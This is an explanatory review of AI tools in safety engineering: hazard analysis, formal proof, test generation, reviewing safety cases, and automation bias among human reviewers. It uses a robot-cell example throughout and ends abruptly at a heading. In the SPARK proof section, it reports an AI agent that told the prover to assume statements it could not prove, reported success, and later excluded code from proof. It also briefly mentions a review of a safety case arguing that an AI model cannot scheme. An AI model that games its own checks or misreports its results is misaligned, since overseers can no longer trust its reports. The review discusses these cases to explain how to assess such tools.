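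The team also ran STPA on the tool itself. One hazard they found was that a model could change between runs without anyone noticing. They used such hazards to derive eight principles for running the tool, such as logging every call and recording the model version. They also wrote 21 principles for the analysis it produces, such as making every safety constraint measurable.

When a pair of Claude models used the tool to analyse its own design, the output covered all 8 principles for running the tool and 18 of the 21 others. A weaker pair covered 3 of the 8 and 12 of the 21. This is limited evidence that the models derived the principles themselves, because the instructions already contained all 29. However, the weaker pair covered 6 of the 8 in one run without any principles in its instructions. Analyses of ordinary hardware under the full instructions almost never mentioned the principles.

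A test with 20 hostile requests gives clearer evidence of a benefit. The requests were designed to make the models invent citations, skip one of the four questions or make similar errors. Adding the 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The team wrote the scoring rules itself, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently.

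The models varied widely in how many unsafe control actions they listed. Across an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system, GPT-4o averaged 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Tetteh and colleagues had no expert analysis for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the extra ones were correct or useful. Their coverage scores rely on searching the text for particular words, so a longer analysis tends to score higher. In an earlier experiment, stronger principles steadily increased coverage, but this pattern disappeared when the team repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

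Self-checking can show that every slot has an entry, but not that the diagram contains everything it should. If the model leaves the gripper out of the robot cell's diagram, the software creates no slots for it, and the analysis still passes. A model can also fill the slot for an unsafe stop with a complete, well-formatted entry that is wrong, such as "not applicable, because stopping is always safe".

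### Adding physical facts

A tool may be more likely to notice that a part could fly out of a robot's grip if it knows that the part is heavy and the grip is weak. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on household robots. Its tool uses rules written by experts to look up physical properties of the people, objects and tasks in a scene, then asks a model how those properties could combine. In one example, a robot carrying hot soup brakes hard when a child runs in front of it, and the soup spills on the child. The tool responds with a requirement to limit braking force when the robot carries something hot.

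The team expanded 48 starting scenes into 365 hazard scenarios, and three reviewers scored a sample of 108 without knowing which method produced each one. The tool averaged 7.26 out of 10 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.43 for the plain model and 5.29 for a model that reasoned step by step about the physics. The reviewers found the step-by-step model's answers repetitive. In a scene about delivering hot water, it listed variations of slipping six times.

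An AI judge scored the scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did, and slightly preferred the step-by-step answers to the plain ones on rare risks. This matters for the second half of the evaluation, which covers the requirements and relies on AI scores alone. In that half, adding text from safety standards without the physical facts did not improve the overall score, which was 7.28 compared with 7.38 for the plain model. The full tool scored 7.97. A company that gives its tool only a library of standards may therefore see little improvement in the requirements.

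### What earlier studies found

The first experiments used ChatGPT with little or no supporting software. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether switching the heater on too early could overheat the water. About 64 per cent of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59 per cent contained an error. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complex.

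*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of an emergency brake and an electricity management system with published expert analyses. When given a single request, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions that the experts had found. When experts reviewed each answer and asked follow-up questions, they and ChatGPT together found everything in the published analyses and more. The comparison does not show how much ChatGPT contributed, because a second group of experts might also have found more without it.

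Tests of ChatGPT for STPA in 2024 had mixed results. In *Hazard analysis in the era of AI*, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas assessed ChatGPT-4's usefulness for STPA. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, who reviewed 90 papers on AI in safety engineering, include it in a group of studies that obtained useful suggestions quickly but had recurring problems with missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries and weak safeguards. In the MIT presentation *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT was given the STPA handbook and asked for a satellite's hazards, but none of those it produced complied with the handbook. It listed component faults, such as a temperature control malfunction, whereas an STPA hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system.

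Newer tools largely address the problems of format and method. Software can force a model to consider every command and reject an entry with no source. The newer results also show more precisely where engineers still need to correct the model, especially in judging controllability and keeping the relevant context. They don't overturn the finding that models do better with experts than alone, and they don't settle whether a tool with expert review finds more than experts would in the same time without the tool.

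### Why completeness is hard to measure

The most important question about a hazard list is how many hazards it misses. An exact answer would require a complete list of the system's hazards, which nobody has before the system goes into use. Even years of operation reveal only the hazards that have caused an accident or a near miss.

Researchers therefore compare a tool's output with an expert's list. Suppose experts find 40 hazards in the robot cell, and a tool finds 30 valid ones, of which 24 are also on the experts' list. The tool's coverage is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. The 6 hazards the experts missed don't raise that score, although they may be the most useful part of the output. For this reason, Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to treat expert lists as a baseline for review instead of the truth, and to record where experts disagree.

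The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone missed. If the tool found 60 per cent of all hazards, as it did of the experts' hazards, then its 30 hazards imply a total of 50. The experts and the tool found 46 between them, which leaves 4. This assumes that the tool finds hazards the experts missed as easily as those they found. Obscure hazards are probably harder for both to find, so the true number missed is likely to be higher. Qi and colleagues use a diagram to sort risks by whether the analysts can identify them and whether the model can. Using both can reduce the number of risks that neither identifies, but nobody can count those that remain.

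Some measures used as substitutes for completeness are misleading. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked four models to analyse a piping diagram using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a standard method in the chemical industry. All four models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Counting entries is no better, because a tool can raise its count by listing the same slip six times.

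There is also a trade-off between accuracy and the number of hazards found. Qi and colleagues found that detailed STPA instructions raised the proportion of correct answers by about 6 percentage points compared with general instructions, but produced about 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command. A company that tunes a tool to give fewer wrong answers should therefore check whether it now misses more real hazards.

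Researchers can also test a tool on past accidents by describing a system as it was before the accident and checking whether the tool lists the hazard that caused it. This works only if the accident was not in the model's training data. For a similar reason, Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend using unpublished or newly built cases.

In the robot cell, the experts could write their own list before they see the tool's, so that the AI draft doesn't influence them. Comparing the two lists would then show which valid hazards the tool found and the workshop missed. If the tool goes first and the experts only edit its list, the project saves more time, but nobody can tell what the experts would have found without the tool.

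## AI tools that check requirements, tests and safety cases

Once a project has a hazard list and requirements, AI tools can help check them, along with the code, tests and safety case. How far anyone can rely on such a tool depends largely on how its answers can be checked.

| What settles the answer | Example from the robot cell | What a correct answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic check, such as a rule engine or a proof checker | Does every hazard link to at least one requirement? | Whether the requirement is the right one |
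| A test with a measurable outcome | Did the arm stop within 0.3 seconds when this worker walked in? | What happens in situations nobody tested |
| A judgement on whether an argument or body of evidence is adequate | Is the nine-frame argument good enough to rely on? | Whether another competent assessor would agree |

A language model can attempt all three, but it is usually the wrong tool for the first kind. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared a language model with ordinary checking software on 112 argument graphs, which are diagrams of claims and the claims that support them, much like a safety case. The researchers planted 404 structural defects, such as duplicate labels, links to nothing, and claims that support each other in a circle. The software catches all of them by design, in about a millisecond per graph. The model, Gemini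 3.7 Flash, caught at least 96 per cent of each type in at least one of three attempts.

The model did worse on the graphs without defects. It flagged 11 of the 112, and on 7 its verdict changed when the question was repeated. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks on everything first, then using language models for the questions those checks can't settle, and people for any that remain.

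Exact checks can only enforce rules that someone has stated. One field in the graphs named the type of reasoning behind each argument, but the researchers had defined it only as free text. The model gave 27 arguments a type that doesn't exist. Neither the software nor a model reviewer could have caught these errors, because nobody had listed the permitted values.

### When AI proposes and a deterministic check decides

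An unreliable tool can do useful safety work if something reliable rejects its mistakes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software, including encryption routines and a messaging client, in SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical proof. A program called GNATprove then proved 49,280 statements about the code, for example that it never reads past the end of a list. When a proof failed, the agent received the error and tried again.

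A proof of this kind covers every possible input and holds no matter who wrote the code. If the agent produces a hundred wrong versions, the project loses only computing time. For the properties the prover covers, the safety argument depends on the prover and the statements it proved, so a project would have to qualify the prover and review the statements.

AI agents can save a lot of human time. For the encryption method FrodoKEM, Philipp reports about six hours of human supervision, compared with the six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work. Including the time spent on review and on building up the agents' instructions, Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human time by a factor of 20 to 40, though this comes from a single comparison.

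However, the agent must not be able to weaken the check. Early in the project, an agent that could not prove some statements told the prover to assume them, then reported success. A person noticed, and the team banned the practice. The agent later excluded sections of code from proof, which had much the same effect. The team could not ban exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs them. An assessor of such a project should ask for a list of every assumption and exclusion. Ordinary software can produce the list, but a person has to decide whether each entry is justified.

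### Why a wrong specification survives a correct proof

A proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong, code proven to meet it can be wrong in the same way, and the proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. Suppose the robot cell's specification requires a stop whenever the detector reports a person. A prover could confirm that the code does this for every possible report, but the arm could still hit someone after a camera cable comes loose, because nobody specified what should happen when no report arrives.

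Philipp found defects of this kind after every proof had succeeded. In FrodoKEM, a routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the error. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving encryption keys. The opening exchange with another computer still worked, and the fault appeared only when the first encrypted message failed in a test with an independently written program.

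AI tools increasingly write specifications too, and some of their mistakes are easy to overlook. In one example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a specification should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one that required only that the numbers not both be even. That specification accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3, so a prover would approve a program that outputs them.

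Trying to prove that software meets its specification sometimes reveals that the specification is wrong. In *KVerus* (2026), a study of AI-written proofs for software in the Rust language, failed attempts led a human expert to conditions missing from the specification. But a specification that demands too little is easy to satisfy, so a proof can succeed without exposing the error. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on 81 flawed specifications. GPT-5.4 flagged 72 of them when it worked on the specifications themselves, but only 41 while writing code and proofs to meet them. For 33, it produced code and a valid proof without objecting. These included 13 of the 17 specifications that were too weak, compared with 20 of the other 64.

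One remedy is to translate the specification back into plain language. In *claimcheck* (2026), one model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing. For the robot cell, the second model would compare the description "stops when the detector reports a person" with the requirement "stops when a person is within reach", and the difference would be easy to see. This comparison is again a language model's judgement, so its result is less certain than the proof.

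The same division of labour is possible inside a safety case. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) describes a tool in which a language model splits a safety claim into smaller claims and translates them into formulas. A solver checks whether the smaller claims imply the larger one, and people can correct the translation. In the robot cell, the claim that the arm stops before a worker reaches it might become the requirement that walking speed times stopping time is less than the distance to the arm. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres in a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, so a distance of half a metre passes. The solver's result would be correct, but the formula leaves out the arm's own movement towards the worker, so someone who knows the machine needs to check the translation.

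### Recall, precision and false reassurance

When no exact check is available, the project needs to know how often the tool misses defects and how often it raises false alarms. Recall is the share of real defects that the tool flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real defects. False reassurance occurs when the tool passes a defective item and people take the pass as evidence that the item is sound.

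Suppose a safety case contains 200 claims, 20 of which lack adequate evidence, and two tools review it.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sound claims flagged | 32 of 180 | 2 of 180 |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | 18 of 50, or 36% | 10 of 12, or 83% |
| Unsupported claims among those passed | 2 of 150, or 1.3% | 10 of 188, or 5.3% |

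Engineers would probably prefer tool B, because five out of six of its flags are right. But it passes half of the unsupported claims. Before any review, one claim in ten was unsupported, and about one in nineteen of the claims that tool B passes is still unsupported. Tool A wastes more of its users' time but gives much less false reassurance, which is why NVIDIA tunes its requirements reviewer for high recall.

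Precision also depends on how common defects are. Bąba and Chudziak's reviewer wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of correct graphs. If half of 1,000 graphs were defective and the reviewer caught them all, about 91 per cent of the graphs it flagged would be defective. If only 10 were defective, it would flag those 10 and about 97 correct graphs, a precision of about 9 per cent. A vendor's precision figure from a test set full of planted defects is therefore a poor guide to precision on a mature project with few defects left.

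A checker with high average recall can still miss every fault of one type. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with 416 faults planted in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's grader caught 91 per cent of the faults, but it passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Similar errors occurred in unaltered records, where agents correctly ordered nothing but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. A check on outcomes could not detect these errors because the outcome was right.

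In the same test, a rule-based checker caught 71 per cent of the faults and a majority vote of language models caught 87 per cent. Together they caught 97 per cent. Each found many faults that the other missed, which is a good reason to combine exact rules with AI review. A safety project should still ask for recall by type of defect, with the most dangerous types listed separately, because the 3 per cent that both missed could all be of one type.

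All these figures come from planted defects, whose number is known. Nobody knows how many natural defects a real safety case contains, so recall on them is as hard to measure as the completeness of a hazard list. Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially those made by deleting a field or breaking a link.

### AI-generated tests and simulated scenes

Testing suits AI tools better than most review work, because a tool can propose a test and the result can be measured. For the robot cell, an AI tool could generate simulated scenes that vary the workers' posture and clothing, the lighting and the position of the carts. A simulator would run each scene through the detector and the arm's controls, then record how far the arm was from the nearest person when it stopped. Running a pointless scene wastes only a few seconds of computing time, and any scene in which the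 arm hits someone is worth an engineer's attention, regardless of whether a person or an AI tool proposed it.

The simulator and the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test has passed, need separate checks. The simulator has to be realistic enough for its results to carry over to the factory. If it renders protective suits as unnaturally shiny, the detector may fail on them in simulation but work in the factory, or the other way round. Philipp recommends reviewing generated tests, because an agent that misread the requirements when writing the code can repeat the mistake in the tests. An oracle based on measured distance is safer than one the model derives from its own reading of the requirements.

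*SWE-Proof* (2026) examined AI-written patches to real software projects from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. An adversarial auditor searched for inputs on which the patches gave wrong results, and found them for 26.8 per cent of the patches that had passed every existing test. Safety standards demand more thorough testing than ordinary software projects do, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to safety validation. It is still a strong argument for adding an adversarial search to a fixed set of tests.

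In another part of the study, the AI agent received a specification along with the task. When the specification was formal, so that a prover could check the patch against it, patches that passed the tests almost always passed verification too, with a loss of only 0.9 percentage points. Requirements in EARS, a structured form of English, brought no comparable improvement. This is awkward for the many safety projects that use structured English for their requirements. A requirement such as "When the detector reports a person, the controller shall stop the arm" is clearer than loose prose, but a prover cannot check code against it until someone translates it into a formal specification.

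Each real failure that a generated test reveals is useful because engineers can fix its cause. But the number of failures is a poor measure of the remaining risk. A tool that searches for failures produces an unrepresentative sample by design, and it may report one underlying weakness as 36 separate failures.

Risk also depends on how often a situation occurs. Suppose workers in fire-protection suits enter the robot cell twice a year, and the detector always misses them. Workers also kneel behind a cart ten times a day, and the detector misses one in a hundred of them. Over 250 working days, it would miss 2 people in suits and 25 people kneeling. A generator that varies clothing would find the first problem in its first scene with a suit, but it would need about 100 kneeling scenes, on average, to find the second. A team that ranked the problems by counting failures in generated scenes might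 therefore put suits first, although kneeling leads to more misses.

A falling number of new failures is ambiguous too. If the tool finds 30 in its first week and 2 in its fourth, few may remain, or the tool may have stopped producing new kinds of tests. A different kind of search would help show which. To estimate the actual failure rate, the team needs a separate set of scenes, sampled according to how often they occur in the hall, and must not tune the detector on them. The estimate applies only as long as the factory keeps working in the same way.

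### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

Whether a whole safety case is convincing is mostly a matter of judgement. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested how language models make that judgement. They used cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common graphical format. A GSN diagram is a tree with the main safety claim, called a goal, at the top. Strategies explain how lower goals support higher ones, and solutions at the bottom point to evidence such as test reports. A goal without support is marked as undeveloped.

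The team took four review criteria from the GSN standard and converted four published safety cases to text, including those for a pain-relief pump, Baidu's self-driving software and an instant-messaging server. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each case against each criterion five times with each of three styles of instruction, which gave 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 scored best overall when given step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

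| Criterion | What the reviewer looks for | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | How each claim links to its evidence | 1.30 | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| Well-formedness | Circular arguments, unsupported claims and other structural errors | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Expressive sufficiency | Whether the argument is complete and unambiguous | 1.25 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Argument criticism and defeat | Whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |

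The reviews were well explained, but they were much less useful on the two criteria that call for the most judgement. Yu and colleagues could not calculate recall or precision because they had no agreed list of the defects in each case. They also didn't measure agreement between the models and a panel of experts. The ratings therefore reflect one informed reader's opinion of the reviews, and the number of serious flaws the models missed is unknown.

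The models disagreed about the safety cases. Their average grades were similar, mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (totally flawed). But their agreement on individual cases ranged from -0.16 to 0.15 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A company could have received quite different grades for the same safety case from different models.

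Many of the typical errors concerned structure. The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different goals, one about infusing too much of the drug and one about infusing too little. Only the second had support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first was unsupported, but Gemini reported that both were. All four models sometimes overlooked undeveloped goals, failed to list every duplicate label or referred to elements that weren't in the case. Ordinary software could find the duplicates and the undeveloped goals without error, so it would make sense to run that check first and give the model a diagram without those defects.

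Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The Gemini model in Bąba and Chudziak's experiment found every duplicate label, but the graphs it checked had at most ten nodes, while the pump's safety case has 27 elements.

The reviewers also saw the argument without the evidence, a problem that a stronger model alone wouldn't fix. They flagged outside documents as inadequate without having been given them. DeepSeek-R1 objected to part of the Baidu case because its test logs might not cover both design and operation. That is a reasonable question, but it applies to almost any log, and answering it requires reading the logs.

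Objections of this kind are called defeaters, which are reasons or evidence that undermine a claim in a safety case. In the robot cell, a good defeater would be that a network which misses someone in one frame may well miss them in the next eight. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers AI-written defeaters that two safety experts had reviewed by hand. The experts had often disagreed about their quality, so the researchers built an automatic grader to make the scores more consistent. Consistent scores help sort a long list, but they don't establish which expert was right, and an assessor might learn more from the disagreement than from a single score.

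*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* illustrates how much work a thorough human review takes. In the safety case, DeepMind argued that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developers. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on this 2026 review. They first read the case independently and noted their concerns. They then searched the literature for counterclaims, weighed how strongly the evidence supported the conclusions, and fully developed the three most promising arguments against the case.

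An AI tool could help with much of this, especially the search for counterclaims. In the SPARK project, a prover rejected the AI's bad proposals. Here the reviewers would have to do that themselves, so a tool that produced 200 plausible objections might slow them down.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides more direct evidence on AI judgement from a different task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

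Claude Fable 5 did best. It scored 60 per cent, but only at its highest effort setting, and 48 per cent at low effort. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice in an estimated 77 per cent of pairs. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the best result was only just distinguishable from chance. Every other model scored within that range.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the models' errors that matter when using AI to compare safety arguments. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though a rubric in their instructions advised against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. A model that reviews a safety case might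 similarly rate a document too highly for following the standard's headings.

The human benchmark is also weak. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They had roughly ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

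The task in TASTE is to pick the better of two proposals, not to assess a product. An assessor of the robot cell has to decide whether one safety case is good enough, and can inspect the machine, question the engineers and demand another test before deciding. TASTE gives reason to doubt that a model's preference can replace an expert's when nothing else can settle the question, but it doesn't give an error rate for AI tools that assess safety cases.

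## How people review AI output, and what they miss

Most projects rely on people to catch AI tools' mistakes. But in experiments, doctors and programmers judged differently after seeing an AI's answer. This matters most for hazard analysis, where reviewers also have to think of what the tool left out.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should not. It leads to errors of commission, where people adopt something wrong, such as the invented half-second stopping time in the robot cell's draft requirements. It also leads to errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it, such as the part that could fly out of the gripper.

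Anchoring is a related effect, in which people's judgements shift towards the first figure or idea they see, even when they know enough to judge for themselves. An engineer who would have allowed 0.3 seconds for the stop might settle on 0.4 after seeing the AI's figure of 0.5.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice and time pressure affected the judgement of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the patches in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but they also abandoned correct estimates after wrong advice, at a rate of about 7 per cent. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Under time pressure, experts did not abandon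 correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the abstract, those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

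These studies mostly concern wrong answers that people could see. A code review experiment is closer to the problem of missing hazards. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews, some from scratch and others starting from a ChatGPT draft. On average, the drafts pointed out 42 per cent of the planted faults. The reviews that started from a draft found a median of 50 per cent, the same as those written from scratch.

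The developers who had a draft kept 89 per cent of its points and added little of importance. They also tended to stay on the lines it mentioned. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the reviews written from scratch. ChatGPT missed, for example, a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. The drafts saved no time, because the developers still had to understand and check each comment. This was true even in a third set of reviews, in which the researchers had secretly made the draft list every planted fault. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and a current model would probably find more of the faults.

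### Four ways an AI draft narrows the analysis

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models these effects mathematically in hazard analysis. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that engineers fail to consider because they started from an AI's list. Siddique describes four causes and gives each a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the engineer's own hazard-finding ability that the cause leaves intact.

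| Cause | How it could happen in the robot cell | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing (α) | The draft is all about collisions, so engineers think of more collisions and not of flying parts | 0.8 |
| Attention (β) | Engineers spend 70 per cent of their effort checking the draft's entries, which leaves 30 per cent for finding others | 0.3 |
| Confidence (η) | An engineer thinks of the flying part but drops it because the AI didn't list it | 0.7 |
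| Time compression (γ) | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

Research outside safety engineering makes some of these causes plausible. Scope framing would produce the narrower line coverage seen in the code-review experiment. As for attention, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes 71 people who tested AI systems for failures with the help of a scenario generator. Of these, 33 used only the generated scenarios. As for time, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The review load grew by the same amount, and AI review largely replaced human review.

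Siddique multiplies the four values because each cause reduces the ability left by the others. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85 per cent of hazards when working alone therefore has less than a 9 per cent chance of finding a given hazard that the AI missed.

### Four ways of working

The size of the effect depends on who sees what and when. In the formulas below, h is the share of safety issues that one person finds alone, and a is the share that the AI finds alone. Siddique sets h at 0.85 and a at 0.65.

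| Arrangement | Formula | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then one person reviews | a + (1 − a)αβηγh | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)³(1 − a) | 88% |
| People do the analysis, AI does auxiliary tasks only | h(1 − εδ) | 84% |
| One person first, then the AI looks for gaps | h + (1 − h)c(1 − r)a | 90% |

Suppose the robot cell has 100 hazards. If the AI goes first, it finds 65. The reviewer keeps all 65 but finds only 3 of the 35 the AI missed, for a total of 68. The same person working alone would find 85. With k reviewers, the term αβηγh becomes 1 − (1 − αβηγh)ᵏ.

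When everyone works separately, nobody can anchor on the AI's list, but shared blind spots remain. Siddique assumes that errors are linked for 30 per cent of issues (ρ = 0.3) and that the whole group misses 40 per cent of those (s = 0.4), so 12 of 100 hazards stay hidden. The three people and the AI find nearly all of the other 88.

In the third arrangement, the AI only formats documents, fills in templates and looks up cross-references to standards. It adds no hazards, so the total cannot exceed the 85 that a person finds alone, and it can be slightly lower because some work that looks clerical affects the analysis. If the AI rewords "the arm may drop or throw the part" as "the arm may drop the part", the list loses the hazard of a flying part. Siddique puts the probability of such a boundary error at 3 per cent (ε) and the share of issues it affects at 50 per cent (δ), which gives 84 hazards.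 If the probability rises to 15 per cent, the formula gives 79.

When the person goes first, they record all 85 of their hazards before the AI starts. The AI could then find 65 per cent of the remaining 15. Siddique reduces this by 30 per cent because the AI anchors on the person's list (r = 0.3), then by 30 per cent again because the person accepts only 70 per cent of the AI's suggestions (c = 0.7). That leaves about 5 new hazards, for a total of about 90.

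### Testing the model

None of these inputs comes from measurements of safety engineers. Siddique calls them illustrative and says measuring them is the most important next step. The percentages therefore depend on assumptions, and some percentages don't follow even if the assumptions are accepted.

The first error concerns how good an AI has to be before it can safely go first. Siddique derives a break-even value for a, above which an AI draft plus one reviewer finds at least as much as the person alone:

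a ≥ h(1 − αβηγ) / (1 − αβηγh)

The paper gives the threshold for accepting a tool as 0.74, but with its own inputs the formula gives 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914, or about 0.84. With an AI that finds 74 per cent of issues, the arrangement would find only 76 per cent, well below the person's 85 per cent.

The 88 per cent figure for separate analyses has a different problem, because it compares three people and an AI with one person. The same formula gives 87.76 per cent for three people without the AI and 87.92 per cent with it, so the extra people account for almost all of the benefit.

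The formulas also give different baselines for one person working alone, 85 per cent in the comparison but only 77.5 per cent if the blind spots in the formula for separate analyses apply. From the lower baseline, adding the AI raises the result to 84.3 per cent, and adding a second person raises it to 86.4 per cent. So the AI would be worth having where a company can spare only one analyst. The blind spots also cap the result at 88 per cent however good the AI is. This means an AI that found 90 per cent alone would find less when combined with three people, which makes no sense.

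Finally, time compression reduces the result only when the AI goes first, although Siddique's definitions also apply it to separate analyses and to the human-first arrangement. This discrepancy hardly affects separate analyses, but it matters a great deal for the human-first arrangement. If managers compress the person's time enough to cut their effectiveness by 15 per cent, the value Siddique suggests for separate analyses, the human-first result falls from 90 to 81 per cent. It stays above the 85 per cent baseline only if the cut in effectiveness is less than about 8 per cent.

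The AI-first arrangement still performs poorly after these corrections. It finds only 70 per cent even with no time pressure, and 73 per cent with three reviewers under pressure. Its weakness comes from the assumption that people who have seen a draft become much worse at finding what it lacks.

The code-review experiment allows a rough check on that assumption. Developers found half of the faults without help. If they had kept that ability after reading a draft that contained 42 per cent of the faults, they would also have found half of the remaining 58 per cent, for a total of 71 per cent. They found only 50 per cent, which implies that they kept a little over a quarter of their ability, compared with the 17 per cent that Siddique assumes before time pressure. The estimate is crude, partly because it mixes an average with a median. The faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder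 for people to find, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Still, the result suggests that Siddique is right that reviewers find less after reading an AI draft, but may overstate how much less.

### Does it matter who goes first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether order matters by assigning 70 American doctors to see a GPT-4 system's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. The doctors who saw it first scored 85 per cent, and those who saw it second scored 82. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75. The 3-point gap could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. However, the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points.

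This seems to contradict Siddique, but the AI in this trial was better than the doctors, averaging 87 per cent alone. If people find 75 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 87, Siddique's formulas also slightly favour AI first, by about 88 to 86. The comparison is loose because a diagnostic score isn't a share of hazards found. The better order therefore depends partly on whether the AI or the person is better at the task. In the Fraunhofer IKS comparison described earlier, experts alone produced more complete hazard lists than the tool did, which favours letting the experts start.

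When the human goes first, seeing their answer can influence the AI's. In a sample of cases from the trial, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. A project can avoid this by giving the AI the description of the robot cell without the engineers' list, then comparing the two lists. In Siddique's human-first formula, removing this effect raises the result from 90 to 92 per cent.

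People may prefer to think of their own ideas before using AI. In ten workshops run by Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, 54 participants listed an AI product's benefits and risks and ways to reduce the risks. One participant said that nobody in the team wanted to use the AI until they had come up with their own ideas. Teams mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and another participant said that people under pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

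The AI helped more with a familiar product than with a specialised one. For a chatbot companion, three teams with AI listed 96 risks and three without it listed 80. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, two teams with AI listed 46 and two without it listed 42. The participants were not transplant specialists, and with so few teams, these differences could reflect who was on each team. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about society and the long term.

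### The case for relying on human review

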